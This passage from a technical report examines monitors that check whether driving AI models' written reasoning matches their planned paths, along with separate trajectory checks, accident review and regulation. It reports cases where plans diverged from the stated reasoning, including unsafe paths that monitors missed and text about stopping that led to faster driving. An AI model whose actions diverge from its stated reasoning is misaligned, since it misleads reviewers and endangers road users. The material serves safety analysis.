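Used as a safety alarm, the best monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones, so only 28% of its alarms were for unsafe paths. A perfect consistency monitor would have done no better, since it would have raised 26 alarms and caught the same seven unsafe paths. Mismatches are still informative, because 27% of the mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matched ones.

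With only nine unsafe paths, if the monitor catches seven, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 40% to 97%. The figures also don't predict how often the monitor would raise an alarm in ordinary driving.

The restriction to outputs with reliable text matters even more. The monitor detected seven of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150 outputs, and eight of the other ten were excluded because their text was unreliable. Running it on the 50 excluded outputs wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the judge receives no camera images and its only information about other road users comes from the text. If the text leaves out a pedestrian, the judge cannot detect the danger to that pedestrian.

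Some unsafe plans also agree with reliable written reasoning, including two of the nine unsafe paths and five of the 15 in a separate set of hazardous scenes. A car can yield too late or change lanes too sharply while still doing roughly what the text describes.

Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5 plans ten times a second in this setup, which leaves 0.1 seconds for each check. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, nearly meets that limit but flags 38 of the 91 safe paths. DeepSeek takes 3.75 seconds, during which a car travelling at 12 metres per second covers 45 metres. Yu, Feng and Elbaum did not time the judge with the highest F1 score, because they ran it through a batch service.

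Consecutive plans overlap, so a monitor may not have to check every one. It could also wait for two alarms in a row. With Qwen as the judge, waiting for the second alarm raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60.

The right setting depends on what the alarm triggers. If the lane-aware monitor reacts only to the lowest score, 77% to 88% of its alarms are correct, but it misses more than half of the mismatches. That might suit an alarm that triggers an emergency manoeuvre, which could be harmful if the alarm is false. A more sensitive setting makes sense for marking plans that an engineer should look at later.

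Yu, Feng and Elbaum also tried two simple monitors that don't read the text. One looks for unusual camera images, and the other raises an alarm if another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds. They caught at most four of the nine unsafe paths. Much stronger path checks exist, so this result doesn't show that reading the text is better than checking the path directly. Alarms also never changed how the car drove in the study, so the results can't show whether the monitors would prevent crashes.

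### When a mistake in the text reaches the wheels

A reviewer might prefer a model whose path follows its text, because its explanations would be more informative. But in the trade-off that Nguyen and colleagues describe, such a model also acts on mistakes in its text.

In tests with text that falsely described the road as clear, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four. Because the tests used simulated images, these results are better treated as a warning than as an estimate of real crash rates.

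However, if the text can mislead the planner, correcting the text can also improve the driving. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, TRUST, to estimate, as Alpamayo 1.5 writes its reasoning, whether that reasoning will be correct. When the estimate falls too low, TRUST favours those of the ten most likely next tokens that are more likely to lead to correct reasoning. The share of texts that an AI judge accepted as correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%.

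In one scene, Alpamayo's written reasoning was to accelerate because the light for going straight was green, although the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. When Karnik and colleagues replaced this reasoning with text about stopping for the arrow, the car slowed towards a stop. The error of the closest of six paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

On 300 difficult simulated clips, steering the text with TRUST reduced the collision rate by 30.4%. Karnik and colleagues chose the clips where the unsteered model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path, so some of the improvement could be luck, because a model that did badly on a clip will often do better on a second attempt. But TRUST also outperformed a method that generated four complete texts and used the best one, and that method would have benefited from the same luck.

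Correcting the text improves a model's actions only if they depend on it. In DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, the same approach (TRUST) raised the accuracy of statements about whether the robot was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the robot's success rate hardly changed.

TRUST could also replace some of the human screening that the consistency monitors relied on. It caught 86.4% of the incorrect texts and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the correct ones. If a monitor used only the texts TRUST accepted, about 5% of them would be incorrect, compared with 24% without screening. But steering with TRUST takes about 2.3 seconds per planning step on a data-centre graphics card, which is too slow for a car that replans ten times a second.

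### Checking the trajectory separately

The best reply to Nguyen and colleagues' trade-off is that the text doesn't have to be the last safeguard. A separate system can check each planned path and replace it if it is dangerous, whatever the text says. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the basic rule:

- if the planned command is in the set of acceptable commands, carry it out;
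- otherwise, carry out a safe fallback, such as slowing down in the current lane.

The monitor decides whether a command is acceptable by predicting what would happen next. It needs no access to the planner's reasoning and could work with a learned planner, although the implementation in the paper uses a rule-based one.

*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) adds a similar switch to LMDrive, a driving VLA. If the planned path conflicts with the navigation command, a rule-based planner takes over. The simulator gives this planner the exact positions of all road users, which a real car would have to estimate from its sensors.

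A rough calculation shows how much a check could help. Suppose the text falsely describes the road as clear in a fraction e of scenes with a pedestrian, the path follows that mistake in a fraction f of those cases, and the check stops a fraction c of the resulting dangerous paths. The danger that gets through is

e · f · (1 − c).

If e is 1%, f is 80% and c is 95%, four scenes in 10,000 remain dangerous, compared with 80 without the check. With the same check, a planner that follows only 10% of the mistakes would leave 0.5 dangerous scenes in 10,000. Faithfulness therefore still leads to more dangerous scenes, but the increase is much smaller than it would be without the check.

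The check has to detect hazards that are missing from the text. If the check and the language model use the same camera features, fog that makes the model miss a pedestrian may make the check miss them too, and c will be much lower in those scenes. A check that uses lidar or radar would be more independent.

If the model writes that the car should proceed but a separate check overrides its plan and stops the car, the written reasoning doesn't explain the stop. The log should record both the original plan and the override, or a reviewer might attribute the braking to the wrong system.

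### Reviewing a planner that uses latent tokens

A trajectory check needs only the path and the surroundings, so it works equally well when the planner uses latent tokens. Scenario tests don't require written reasoning either. Engineers can place a pedestrian at different distances, change the lighting and the car's speed, and see whether the car brakes in time.

The number of tests limits what a clean result can establish. If the car brakes correctly in all of n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is approximately

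3 / n.

After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%, which would be far too high for pedestrians on a crossing. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to conditions like those tested.

Probes of the latent vectors can help engineers find the cause of a failure. Decoded text should count only as commentary unless tests that alter those vectors have shown that the text describes what the planner uses.

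Commentary can still be useful for monitoring. If it mentions a pedestrian and the planned path has the car speeding up, an alarm is reasonable even though the planner never received the commentary.

### A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian

*Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (Balcombe, 2023) uses the example of Molly, a girl who is hit by a car while crossing a road alone. Suppose that a driving VLA controlled the car, and that its log from two seconds before the collision contains the words "yield to the pedestrian". A reviewer could not conclude from this alone that the model decided to yield and the brakes failed, because the trajectory it planned may not have matched its written reasoning.

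The reviewer should start by comparing the planned trajectory with the car's actual motion. If the plan would have stopped the car in time but the car didn't follow it, the fault lies in the controller or the brakes, and the reviewer can establish this without the written reasoning.

If the car did follow its plan, the plan may have braked too gently. At 12 metres per second and 20 metres from the pedestrian, the car needs to slow by

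12² / (2 × 20) = 3.6 metres per second squared.

If the car brakes at only 2 metres per second squared under the plan, it reaches the pedestrian two seconds later at 8 metres per second. A consistency monitor might well accept this plan, because the car slows down and the written decision to yield doesn't specify how hard to brake.

It is harder to draw a conclusion when the reasoning mentions a pedestrian but the plan doesn't slow down at all. In any design, the mention is some evidence that the part of the model that wrote it had detected the pedestrian, although these models also sometimes describe things that aren't there. What the reviewer can conclude about the planner depends on the design.

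| Design | What the reviewer may infer from "yield to the pedestrian" |
|---|---|
| Action tokens after the text (AutoVLA) | The sentence could have influenced the path, but most rewritten decisions barely changed AutoVLA's path in tests, so it is weak evidence of what the planner was doing. |
| Separate decoder that reads the KV cache (Alpamayo 1.5) | The sentence probably pushed the path slightly towards braking, but other inputs may have outweighed it. |
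| Planning token (ORION) | The sentence reveals almost nothing about the planner's decision. In simulation, text about stopping for a pedestrian made the car drive faster. |
| Short command to a planner (Senna-2) | If the log shows that the planner received "decelerate", the planner failed to follow it. The longer reasoning may or may not have produced that command. |
| Path written before its explanation (OmniDrive) | The sentence can't have influenced the path. |
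| Latent tokens with decoded text (OneVL) | The decoder may have taken the pedestrian from the camera image, so the sentence doesn't show that the planner used that information. |

Rerunning the model on the logged inputs could provide the evidence about this particular path that the written reasoning lacks. The reviewer would need the camera images, past motion, instructions and random numbers from the log, along with the exact version of the model. If the rerun reproduces the path, the reviewer can change one input at a time and see whether the path changes.

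For a model that writes its reasoning before the path, the reviewer could replace the sentence about the pedestrian with one about a clear road and recompute everything that depends on it. If the new plan is faster, the original sentence was slowing the car, but not enough. The reviewer could then restore the sentence and erase the pedestrian from the images. If neither change affects the path, the planner probably wasn't responding to the pedestrian, and the next inputs to test would be the car's speed and recent motion.

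Without a replay, the reviewer can report that the text mentioned the pedestrian but, for most of these designs, cannot conclude that the car decided to yield.

### What regulators ask for

Current rules focus on evidence about the whole driving system. The UN adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They consist of a global technical regulation, which countries can build into their own rules, and a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale.

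UN Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. Countries have six months from 28 July to block it, according to a treaty notice (United Nations, 2026).

According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the safety case as a set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data.

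Model-written explanations aren't among the requirements listed in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), in which the US road safety agency asked for views on the draft global regulation. The paragraphs of Regulation 185 quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* don't mention them either. Those paragraphs are about testing, and require manufacturers to show that simulation, track tests and road tests together cover the situations the car could reasonably encounter. Foretellix sells software for this purpose, so it has a commercial interest in quoting these paragraphs.

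The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, also cover safety management, traffic scenarios, validation of test results and reporting of data from vehicles in use. For the UK, TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* describes work on a dataset that would help regulators check a manufacturer's safety claims.

Two technical standards take a comparable approach. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and also calls for a reasoned argument that the AI is safe enough.

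On these descriptions, a manufacturer could include a car's explanations in its safety case, but it would have to show why they support a particular claim. Regulation 185 directs assessors to consider the "coverage, consistency, and relevance" of the tests behind a safety case. Tests that rewrite the reasoning and measure how the planned path changes would be directly relevant to a claim about what causes the car to brake, while sensible explanations would have little relevance to it, however many there were.

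Developers have barely begun to make such arguments for driving VLAs. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, the model that drove better on some routes with its language switched off. Their two reusable arguments cover rejecting dangerous instructions from users and accepting safe ones. They list commentary on the driving as one of SimLingo's functions, which is different from using it as evidence that a planned path is safe.

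Monitoring after approval may be a more realistic use of the reasoning at present. A manufacturer could count mismatches between text and path across its fleet and have engineers review the scenes where they increase. False alarms would take some engineering time but wouldn't make a car brake unnecessarily.

Any claim that the text is faithful would also need new evidence after each update. A UN document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version that the manufacturer must validate again. The differences between Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 show that a test of one version can be a poor guide to the next, even when both have the same architecture.
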